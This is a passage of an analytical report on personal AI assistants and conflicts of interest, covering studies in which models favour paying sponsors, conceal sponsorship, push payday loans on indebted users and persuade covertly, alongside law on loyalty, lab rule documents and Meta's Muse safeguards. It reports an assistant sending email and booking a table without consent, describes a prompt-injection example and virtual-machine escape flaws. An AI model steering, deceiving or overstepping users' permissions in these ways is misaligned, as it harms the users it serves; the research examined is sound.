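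Careful accounts would not help Ruth much either. Suppose the tilt makes her spend $10 more a month, and her monthly spending normally varies with a standard deviation of $100. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, she would need (2.8 × 100 / 10)² = 784 months of accounts, or about 65 years. She would also need to know what she would have spent on average without the tilt. A researcher could detect the same change with one month's accounts from about 1,600 users of the tilted assistant and 1,600 users of an untilted one, if spending varied no more between people than it does between Ruth's months. It varies more, so the researcher would need larger groups, but a provider with 100 million users has enough people to form them.

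Proving that a company favours its own services can take years, even when the results are public. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping service a prominent place in search results and pushing rival services down. The Commission had opened its investigation in 2010, and the EU's highest court did not uphold the fine until 2024. Anyone could have run those searches, but only Ruth can see what her assistant tells her, which would make similar favouritism harder to prove.

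### How providers earn their money

A provider that depends on Ruth's subscription has good reason to serve her well, because she may otherwise cancel, but it also gains if cancelling is difficult. A flat monthly fee creates another, less obvious conflict, because the provider pays for the computing power each extra search uses. An assistant that compares three contracts instead of thirty is cheaper to run, and Ruth will not know if it missed a better one.

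Advertising gives the provider a second set of customers, the advertisers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million from them within six weeks. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. A provider that keeps such a promise still earns more when people chat for longer and reveal more about what they plan to buy.

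Advertisers have long paid for people's attention. In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that language models could create a market in intentions, in which companies bid for early signs of what someone is about to do and for the chance to influence it. If Ruth tells her assistant that she feels overworked, a holiday company might pay to have it suggest a holiday before she has decided she wants one. Much of their evidence comes from companies' announcements, research and product features, so it is better evidence that companies want such a market than that one already works.

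On 21 October 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a purchase (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping is already the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is over $200. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its other apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more than that. If a user spent $6,000 a year through Muse, Meta would need an average fee of 5% to make $300.

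With a 5% fee, Meta would earn $20 if Muse ordered Ruth's $400 coat, $10 if it found her one for $200, and nothing if it persuaded her to keep the money for her house fund. If shops paid different fees, Meta would also gain by sending her to the shop that paid most. Charging every shop the same rate would remove only that last incentive. The fee therefore rewards Meta when Muse puts what Ruth wants in the moment ahead of the goals she set in January.

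Meta also needs the income. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 91% to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* (Stanciuc, 2026). Osmonbekov reports that it was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter. In *Meta's Muse AI*, Sunny K S links these costs to Zuckerberg's wish to start charging transaction fees sooner. Azhar (2026) writes in *Your agent, whose interests?* that digital butlers such as Muse, if they work, "end up standing between you and everything you buy".

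### Will a model favour a sponsor?

A financial motive matters less if the model does not act on it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The standing instructions suggested but did not require that the model put those airlines first. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost roughly half as much.

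Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose circumstances suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An assistant connected to a user's bank account would have direct evidence of their wealth.

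In another test, the user had already picked an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. Claude had favoured sponsors least of those four models in the first test, but when it brought up a sponsored alternative in this one, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

The models did what the company asked, as a salesperson would, which is a fair defence of a travel agency's chatbot but a weaker one of an assistant that people hire to act for them. In both cases, the experiment shows that a controller needs to apply little pressure to get this behaviour.

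Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. Asking for the table is an easy and impressive defence, and Ruth could add the request to her permanent instructions. But it worked in a test with only two flights, both shown to the model. If a controller chooses which 20 of 2,000 products to show the model, a neutral table of those 20 will still favour the sponsors.

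They also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe serious money problems. OpenAI's two models promoted the lenders in all 200 conversations, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that would also have included warnings against a lender, but a manual check suggested that this was rare. Wu and colleagues found a lower rate of 71% for the newer GPT-5.1.

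An audit like this can easily go wrong. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that graded the replies used up its word limit before producing a verdict. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%, so a regulator relying on that result would have cleared the models.

These customers were simulated. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 real people choose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". They measured detection by asking participants which books the system had promoted and scoring the share of their answers that were correct. Anyone who had noticed no promotion scored zero.

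| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

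Showing the books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The warning and labels did not reduce this effect by a statistically significant amount. Hiding the persuasion weakened it, so a controller who wants to avoid detection has less influence. Even so, the hidden version led 18 more people in every hundred to choose one of the books than the search page did, nine times the 2% in the calculation above.

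The participants may not have lost much. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. When offered a dollar for their book, persuaded participants were no more likely to take it than anyone else. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of them switched to taking the dollar. A product whose seller pays for promotion is more likely to be overpriced than one chosen at random, so real steering could cost users more.

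People who used the chatbot were also more satisfied than people who used the search page. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) describes the general danger that people trust an assistant that seems supportive while it serves somebody else's goals. It lists covert advertising, political propaganda and surveillance among the harms. Its argument is conceptual, but the satisfied chatbot users in Salvi and colleagues' study fit the description.

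### What agents buy when nobody is steering them

An assistant can also favour one seller because of quirks in its model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked three models to choose one of eight similar products, such as staplers or toothpaste. They randomly varied the positions, labels, prices and ratings to measure the effect of each. The table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance of selection.

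| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

So the agents were less likely to choose openly advertised products but more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. In Allouah and colleagues' statistical model, each product has a score, and its chance of selection is proportional to e raised to the power of that score. For Claude, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to the score, while multiplying the price by x subtracts 1.623 × ln(x). The two effects cancel out when x = e^(1.060/1.623) = 1.92. A seller with the label could therefore charge 92% more and Claude would be just as likely to choose its product. For Gemini the figure is 138%. The shop awards the label, not the assistant's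 provider, so the shop has a great deal of power over the agents' choices.

All three models also chose products in the top row more often, but the columns they favoured differed, and telling them to ignore position barely helped. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, its bias switched from the bottom row to the top, so some sellers would have gained customers and others lost them without changing anything. Sellers can also learn to exploit such biases. After a second AI rewrote one product's description, that product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, although most individual rewrites had no significant effect.

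*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team nearly all at Microsoft, went further by putting AI agents on both sides of a simulated market. Each customer's assistant received a request, such as a particular meal at a restaurant with live music, and had to question the businesses' agents, compare offers and pay. Customers gained the value of the meal minus its price if it met the whole request, and otherwise lost what they had paid. If Ruth values the right dinner at $20, she gains $11 when she gets it for $9, and loses $7 when her assistant pays $7 for one without the music.

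With good search results, some assistants came close to the best possible outcome. But when the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and hardly ever took the third. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food.

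All of these models are at least a year old. Allouah and colleagues found that newer ones made fewer elementary mistakes, but the problem remains. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on websites designed to influence their choices and found them highly susceptible. More reasoning changed which kinds of nudge worked but did not remove the effect. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that models acting as travel assistants can become far too willing to pay when cues suggest that the user likes expensive things. If Ruth's notes include a luxury hotel booked for her parents' anniversary, her assistant might overspend on her holidays for years.

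### Telling steering from bias

An auditor can separate deliberate steering from a model's own bias by changing who pays and keeping everything else the same. If an assistant recommends an internet company to 60% of users while the company pays, and to 45% when it stops, the payment accounts for 15 of the 60 points. Wu and colleagues chose their sponsors at random, as did Salvi and colleagues, so the models' existing biases cannot explain those results. In the two simulated markets, no controller had anything to gain, and Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes.

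Outsiders can't randomly choose which shops pay Meta. They could compare Muse's recommendations before and after a shop starts paying, but the shop might also improve its website or cut its prices that month. None of the experiments tested Muse, dots, Spark or Duet.

The distinction is also hard to draw in practice. A provider might discover that its model favours a paying partner and decide not to fix it. No one would have written an incriminating instruction, but Ruth would be no better off than if someone had. Even an unintended bias can reshape a market when millions of people use the same model, whereas a human shop assistant's preference would affect only one shop. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time.

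### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg's essay contains the best-known argument that personal agents will spread power instead of concentrating it. He argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check, so the danger is that only a few of them will have superintelligence. A person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now.

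The example assumes that each lawyer works for their client. Suppose instead that one firm employs the lawyers on both sides of every case, writes their instructions and keeps their notes. The two clients are still evenly matched, but the firm has more power than either, and a client who wanted to sue it would be at a serious disadvantage. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes the same point with the phrase "access is not power".

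The essay Meta published tries to answer this. Zuckerberg wants agents to share the user's goals instead of the company's, and argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent that works against them. He also wants several competing AI laboratories, widely available open models, and an independent board with the power to approve safety criteria for new releases. The trust argument is the weakest of these, because it requires people to notice when an agent is working against them. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't notice, and Sabour and colleagues' participants mostly praised assistants that had a hidden aim.

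Jeremy Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* rejects Zuckerberg's choice between an elite that controls superintelligence and a Meta that hands it out. It argues that society could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm and enforce privacy law. The technology newsletter Platformer complained that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when people may be unable to control the systems at all. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

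Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar accept that agents could give people more power, but only if the right people control them. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), they argue that agents run by the companies that already dominate search, messaging and shopping will increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen those companies' dominance. They call for "agent advocates" that answer to the user. This would require public access to computing power and capable models that platforms do not own, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

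Osmonbekov reports that Meta is already developing its own standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart, to define how customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. The protocol could help the advocates that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want if any agent can use it on equal terms, but it will hinder them if Meta's agents get better terms than others. Such advocates would also be difficult to fund, because running an agent all day is expensive, and an advocate that takes no fees from sellers has to charge its users or find a public funder.

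*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, considers how people could lose power without any company scheming to take it. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, and people will lose the means to correct them. These changes would reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence governments that no longer need those workers' taxes.

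Personal assistants mainly affect people's role as customers. A restaurant that wanted Ruth's money used to have to please her, but now it may only have to get her assistant to choose it, and in Bansal and colleagues' simulation the assistants favoured restaurants that replied quickly. Assistants could also make customers more powerful. In the same simulation, assistants built on the leading models did better than a shopper who simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they asked about everything else before choosing. A restaurant that could no longer rely on customers being too busy to compare would have to improve. Kulveit and colleagues' argument covers whole societies over decades, so an experiment with restaurants can't confirm or refute it.

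### Can users simply leave?

Providers have reasons to behave well. At least four large companies now offer personal assistants, and a scandal at one would send customers to the others. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days of public complaints. Secret steering also takes accomplices who could talk to a journalist, because engineers can read the standing instructions and favoured sellers know they are paying.

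Suppose a provider keeps $1.2 billion a year, a tenth of the $12 billion that its tilt moves. If the chance of exposure is 5% each year, the tilt is profitable on average unless exposure would cost more than $24 billion. It might well cost that much for a company that people trust with their bank accounts. Reputation is therefore a serious restraint on a secret instruction, but a much weaker one on a bias that nobody ordered and that the provider can plausibly call a mistake.

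Competition works only if people can leave. Suppose Ruth discovers that her assistant is costing her $10 a month that a rival would not. To switch, she would have to reconnect her accounts and spend weeks correcting an assistant that knows nothing about her. She would pay $300 to avoid that trouble. Switching would save her $360 over three years, so she should do it. But if she weights future benefits by 0.7, as she does with swimming, the saving is worth only $252 to her today, and she stays. If she considers switching next month instead, both the trouble and the saving are in the future, so the move is worth 0.7 × (360 − 300) = +$42 to her, and every month she plans to leave the following month.

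Switching also gets harder as the assistant learns more about her. In the 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer showed that when switching is hard, companies tend to compete hard for new customers and then charge them more once they are stuck. Generous free plans in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how providers will treat users in 2036. A right to take their notes to a rival would help users, although a new model might not use the notes as well.

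Ruth could also do without a provider by hosting her own assistant with OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. Suitable models are becoming easier to get. Meta already lets people download and alter one of its models and intends to release a version of the more powerful Muse Spark, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. But somebody else would still have trained the model, and shops would still decide which products get an "Overall Pick" label. Allouah and colleagues' agents were biased even without instructions from a sponsor.

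Few people have the skill or patience to do this, but a few might be enough to help everyone else. A consumer organisation could give the same hundred shopping requests to Muse and an agent running on the organisation's own computer, then publish the differences. Some differences would be innocent, since two models rarely make all the same choices. If they consistently favoured the shops that paid Meta the most, Meta would have to explain why.

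## Legal and technical safeguards: what they require and what they leave open

If a consumer organisation showed that Muse favours shops that pay Meta, it would not be obvious which rule Meta had broken. A financial adviser who did this to a client would be in serious trouble, because advisers owe their clients a *duty of loyalty*, a legal obligation to act in another person's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. Some legal scholars want to extend that duty to software like Ruth's assistant.

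### What loyalty requires of a human adviser

In the early 1960s, an American investment newsletter bought shares, recommended them to its subscribers and sold them once the price rose. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the regulator could force the newsletter to disclose this practice without proving that any subscriber had lost money. A similar rule would help Ruth, who would need decades of accounts to prove a loss.

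The Securities and Exchange Commission restated the duty in 2019. An adviser must remove a conflict of interest or describe it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Saying that a conflict "may" exist is not enough when it does exist. Investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment got a vaguer warning about their bank's chatbot, and it made no measurable difference. Even precise disclosure can backfire. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

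Lawyers face stricter rules. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, a lawyer may accept payment from a third party only if the client gives informed consent and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgement. A lawyer cannot represent both sides of a lawsuit, even if both agree. If one company ran all of Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers, it would have difficulty complying with that rule, because its lawyers could end up on both sides of the same case.

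Suppose Ruth's house fund has reached $20,000 and she asks her assistant where to keep it. Account A pays 4% interest. Account B pays 3.5%, and its bank gives the assistant's provider $100 for each new customer. Choosing B would cost Ruth $100 a year. A human adviser under the 2019 standard could not justify recommending B just by disclosing the payment, because the advice must also be in Ruth's best interest, and B is worse unless it has some other advantage. EU law goes further by barring investment advisers who call themselves independent from keeping any commission.

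But these rules cover investments, and an ordinary savings account usually isn't one. In the United States, the assistant can probably suggest B as long as it doesn't mislead her. A 2010 law comes closest to preventing this. It forbids financial firms to take unreasonable advantage of people who reasonably rely on them to act in their interests. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that comparison websites could break this law by steering people to products that earned the website more. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The law is still in force, but a provider now has less reason to expect the Bureau to apply it to an assistant.

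### Extending the duty to software

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a broader duty in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016). A fiduciary, such as a doctor, is someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit. Patients have to tell doctors private things to get help, can't easily check how the doctor uses that information, and rely on the doctor's promise to be trustworthy. Balkin argued that users are in a similar position with companies that collect their data, so these companies should owe them care, confidentiality and loyalty. The companies could still make money from the data, but they could not win people's trust and then use the data against them. As an example of what the duty would forbid, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard described a map service that calls a route the best because a pancake restaurant on the way has paid it $20.

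Ruth's assistant fits this argument better than a social network does, because it acts on her behalf. But the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, so the software does not owe her the loyalty that a human agent would. Any such duty would have to fall on the provider.

Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner applied the idea to AI in "AI Loyalty" (2020). They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest transparent and puts users' interests first. They suggest developers treat loyalty as a design goal, alongside privacy and fairness, and discuss ways to encourage it, from market pressure to strict regulation. Market pressure looks like the weakest of these, given how few of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed which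 books the chatbot was promoting.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen replied to Balkin in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). Most large American technology companies were incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to serve shareholders. Khan and Pozen questioned how a company that earns its money by exploiting users' data could also be loyal to those users. They feared that courts would settle for a weak version of the duty, and that the reassuring language would draw attention away from stronger measures, such as limiting companies' size or banning some business models.

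Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit how they may do it, as safety rules already do. This answers the narrow legal point, but the practical worry remains and depends on how the provider makes money. A company funded by subscriptions could accept a duty of loyalty without changing much. Meta plans to charge shops a fee on Muse's sales, so a strict duty would require it either to find another source of income for Muse or to keep the fee from influencing the advice and let outsiders check that it does.

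Even an assistant with no outside income would have to decide what to do when Ruth asks for $3,000 for a holiday from the fund she told it in January to protect. A duty of loyalty to Ruth doesn't settle this, because both instructions came from her. The lawyers' rules come closest to an answer. The client sets the objectives, the lawyer gives candid advice, and the lawyer may take protective steps only if the client's ability to make decisions is seriously impaired. Wanting a holiday doesn't meet that standard. This approach resembles Mill's treatment of the risky bridge, but it was designed for clients who see a lawyer a few times a year and gives little guidance for software that could warn Ruth several times a day.

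A duty of loyalty would not prevent over-optimisation either. An assistant with no conflict of interest could act sincerely, at Ruth's request, and still raise the time she spends on saving from two hours a week to nine.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. A system breaks the main rule if it meets several conditions together:

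- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

A second rule bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only when the harm is significant. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

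| What the assistant does | Does it influence the user improperly? | Is the harm significant? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets Ruth to swim by playing on her fear of the illness that killed her father | Yes | Probably not, if she is healthier | Probably not |
| Hides a shop's payment, so that Ruth spends $10 a month more | Probably | Doubtful, at $3,600 over thirty years | Doubtful |
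| Presses a payday loan on someone with serious debts | Probably, by exploiting their situation | Yes | Probably |

The harm requirement leaves room for manipulation that is meant to help. The Act's preamble says that harm may build up over time, which makes the second case arguable, though a court would first need evidence of how the assistant chose. Older consumer law is more useful there because it forbids traders to show search results without clearly disclosing payments for a higher ranking, whether or not the payment does significant harm. A single suggestion in a chat may not count as a search result, though, particularly if Ruth never asked for it.

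These rules now matter for Muse because Meta has brought it to the EU. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* predicts scrutiny of how Meta handles sensitive information, builds profiles, combines data from its services and explains automated decisions. Data protection law could help Ruth see what a provider holds about her, but it does not specify which internet contract the provider should put first.

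The planned Digital Fairness Act may fill some of the gaps. The Commission has said it should deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act does not bind any provider as of December 2026.

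In the United States, no federal law imposes a general duty of loyalty on providers of personal assistants. Since 2018, senators have repeatedly introduced the Data Care Act, which would create such a duty for online services, but Congress has not passed it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can punish a broken promise more easily than disloyalty. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The Commission would have an obvious case if that turned out to be false, but a harder one if Muse favoured a shop and Meta had promised nothing about it.

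State laws cover other parts of the problem. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, points out that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. Ruth would still have to show that the company had wronged her and caused her loss. Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the companion is not human if users could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It exempts software used only for certain practical purposes, such as customer service, so it might apply to an assistant that also talks Ruth through her loneliness. Texas forbids AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. None of these laws addresses whether an assistant may recommend Account B.

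Vogel also describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Because it targets damage, the proposal would be unlikely to cover an assistant that oversells products such as coats.

### What laboratories tell their models

The companies' own documents cover Ruth's evening more fully than any of these laws. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and the constitution treats both flattery and moralising as failures of care. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for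 their users, but may not direct it to work against those users' basic interests.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives a clearer order of steps. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. It must not manipulate people or selectively leave things out to pursue its own agenda. Since October 2025, the document has also included an instruction for models to support users' relationships with other people.

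Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and must accept being shut down. These requirements would protect Ruth's power to stop her assistant, but they give less guidance on what the assistant should say before she stops it.

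Under the Anthropic and OpenAI documents, Ruth's assistant could mention that she has cancelled on Tom before, and should then send the apology. Neither document makes her January goals binding merely because they came first. The assistant's long memory and background process raise harder questions. One reminder respects her choice, but a reminder before every purchase for ten years would pressure her. A rule about how to answer a request also does not settle when an assistant should speak unprompted.

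Evidence that models follow these documents is patchy. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 always wrote the executive's message, as the rule about respecting decisions requires, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom did. Claude's result alone doesn't prove a breach of Anthropic's constitution, because asking once what has changed is consistent with the constitution if Claude writes the message when the executive insists. Claude's failure to disclose sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' flight test is harder to reconcile with a rule about users' interests, although Anthropic released the model used in that test before it published the constitution. Compliance with Microsoft's code can't be tested yet, because the company had not used the draft in training.

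The documents also constrain the model more than the company. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was flattering because of how OpenAI had trained it, whatever its rules on flattery were at the time. A company can rewrite its document at any time, and a user who downloads an open model can ignore it. Publishing the rules still has some value because researchers can test models against them.

### Technical measures

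Some safeguards don't depend on the model's good behaviour. The main ones are a separate computer for each user, a permission layer that checks what leaves that computer, a record of actions, encryption that prevents the provider from reading the user's data, and the option to run the assistant oneself or switch providers.

| Measure | Over-optimisation | Manipulation | Steering and hidden power |
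|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computer and permission layer | No effect | No effect on what the assistant says | Keeps out many intruders, but not the provider |
| Record of actions | Helps if Ruth looks for patterns | Shows what was sent, but not why it worked | Shows the purchase, but not necessarily the rejected options |
| Encryption against the provider | No effect | Stops staff from studying her weaknesses, but not the model | Protects her data, but does not make the advice loyal |
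| Self-hosting | No effect | Removes the provider's motive | Removes the provider's instructions, but not the model's biases |
| Moving to another provider | May carry over an outdated picture of her | Makes it easier to leave | Makes it easier to leave |

Meta's design for Muse is the best documented. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta's engineers assumed an attacker might take over the agent and tried to limit the damage. Each user gets a virtual machine, a software version of a separate computer, in Meta's data centres. The agent works in one compartment of it with the user's files and the tools it needs. Security services run outside that compartment, and full administrator rights inside the compartment do not extend outside it. Separate models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs.

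Everything the agent sends to the outside world has to pass through the Sentinel, a separate program that the agent can't override. The Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the action and, if none does, asks the user directly. Constantin adds that the permissions distinguish between reading and writing and expire after a time. Passwords and card numbers are stored separately, so Muse can use them without seeing them.

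A web page selling coats could contain hidden text telling AI agents to email their users' bank statements to the shop. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model may treat text it reads as an instruction. Ruth's assistant might follow the instruction, but the Sentinel would find no permission for the email and ask her before sending it. The Sentinel would not stop her from buying a coat on impulse, because it checks only whether an action is authorised.

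A check of this kind would address real failures. Vogel reports that Instinct, a rival personal assistant, sent an email on an investor's behalf without consulting her. Another investor asked it to look for available restaurant tables, and it booked one, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. One tester received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting the account, so withdrawing a permission does not always take effect immediately.

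Virtual machines can fail to contain what runs inside them. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Meta's engineers found several ways out of Muse's virtual machines in the weeks before its release. According to a Meta source and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. The effort to strengthen the system began less than two weeks before the launch. Meta found these flaws before the public could use Muse, which is how testing should work, and it offers up to $300,000 to outsiders who report new ones. But the source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A breach could give an intruder access to everything Ruth had told her assistant.

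Attackers can also bypass the virtual machine. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already on a user's Mac could hijack Muse through its app, a flaw that Meta quickly fixed. Wardle advised people not to install Muse, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Amazon has blocked Muse from its website as "unauthorized AI". The block may protect Amazon's customers, but it also protects Amazon from an assistant that might send them to other retailers.

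Meta says that Muse keeps a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. With such a record, Ruth could discover that she had cancelled on Tom forty times in a year. If the Sentinel kept its own log of outgoing messages, she could also catch a false report that an apology had gone out. Neither record would list the dinners that the assistant decided not to suggest. Records are also often less complete than people expect. In a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran with senior executives, the imaginary company could not reconstruct what its agent had done.

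### A version that Meta cannot read

For now, Ruth has to trust Meta with everything in her virtual machine. Meta's policy forbids its staff to look inside, but a Meta vice president acknowledged that the company technically could, SiliconANGLE reports. Meta may also use conversations with Muse to train its models unless users turn this off, according to *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026).

In September Meta promised a Muse Confidential VM for "later this year", encrypted with a key that only the user holds. It had apparently not arrived by early December. Until it does, as Constantin observes, Meta's promise to keep conversations away from advertising "is a policy rather than a property of the system".

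The technique behind it, confidential computing, relies on special processors that keep a program's memory encrypted while the program runs. Someone who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data. But a user also needs to know which program is running, since a malicious program could copy everything out. The processor therefore computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip. In a check called attestation, the user's phone verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions. It sends the user's data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on the list.

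Meta already uses the method elsewhere. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that nobody, including Meta, can read the data during processing, that any attempt to weaken this guarantee either shuts the system down or becomes publicly visible, and that outside researchers can check both. In Meta's private chatbot mode, the internet company Cloudflare hosts the public list, and entries can be added but not removed, according to *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*. For Muse, Meta plans to publish the programs and let selected security firms inspect the source code.

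If this works, a Meta employee could not browse Ruth's notes, and a court could not order Meta to hand over what it cannot read. That would reduce Meta's power over her, but it would not make the assistant loyal to her.

Suppose Meta adds one line to the assistant's standing instructions: "When two products are similar, prefer the shop that pays us." The line becomes part of the approved software, so Ruth's phone checks the fingerprint, finds that it matches and sends her data. Inside the sealed machine, the assistant reads her notes, works out which coat she is most likely to accept and recommends one from a paying shop. Meta never sees her notes and doesn't need to, because it chose the model and wrote the instructions. It collects its fee when she buys the coat. Attestation proves which program Ruth is using, but somebody still has to find out whether that program serves her interests.

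If the public list covers the model and its standing instructions as well as the surrounding software, Meta can't secretly give one city a different version. Researchers could then read the instructions and test the same model that Ruth uses. But if the instructions arrive later from an ordinary server, the list won't show when they change. It also won't show whether the model learned in training to prefer shops that pay.

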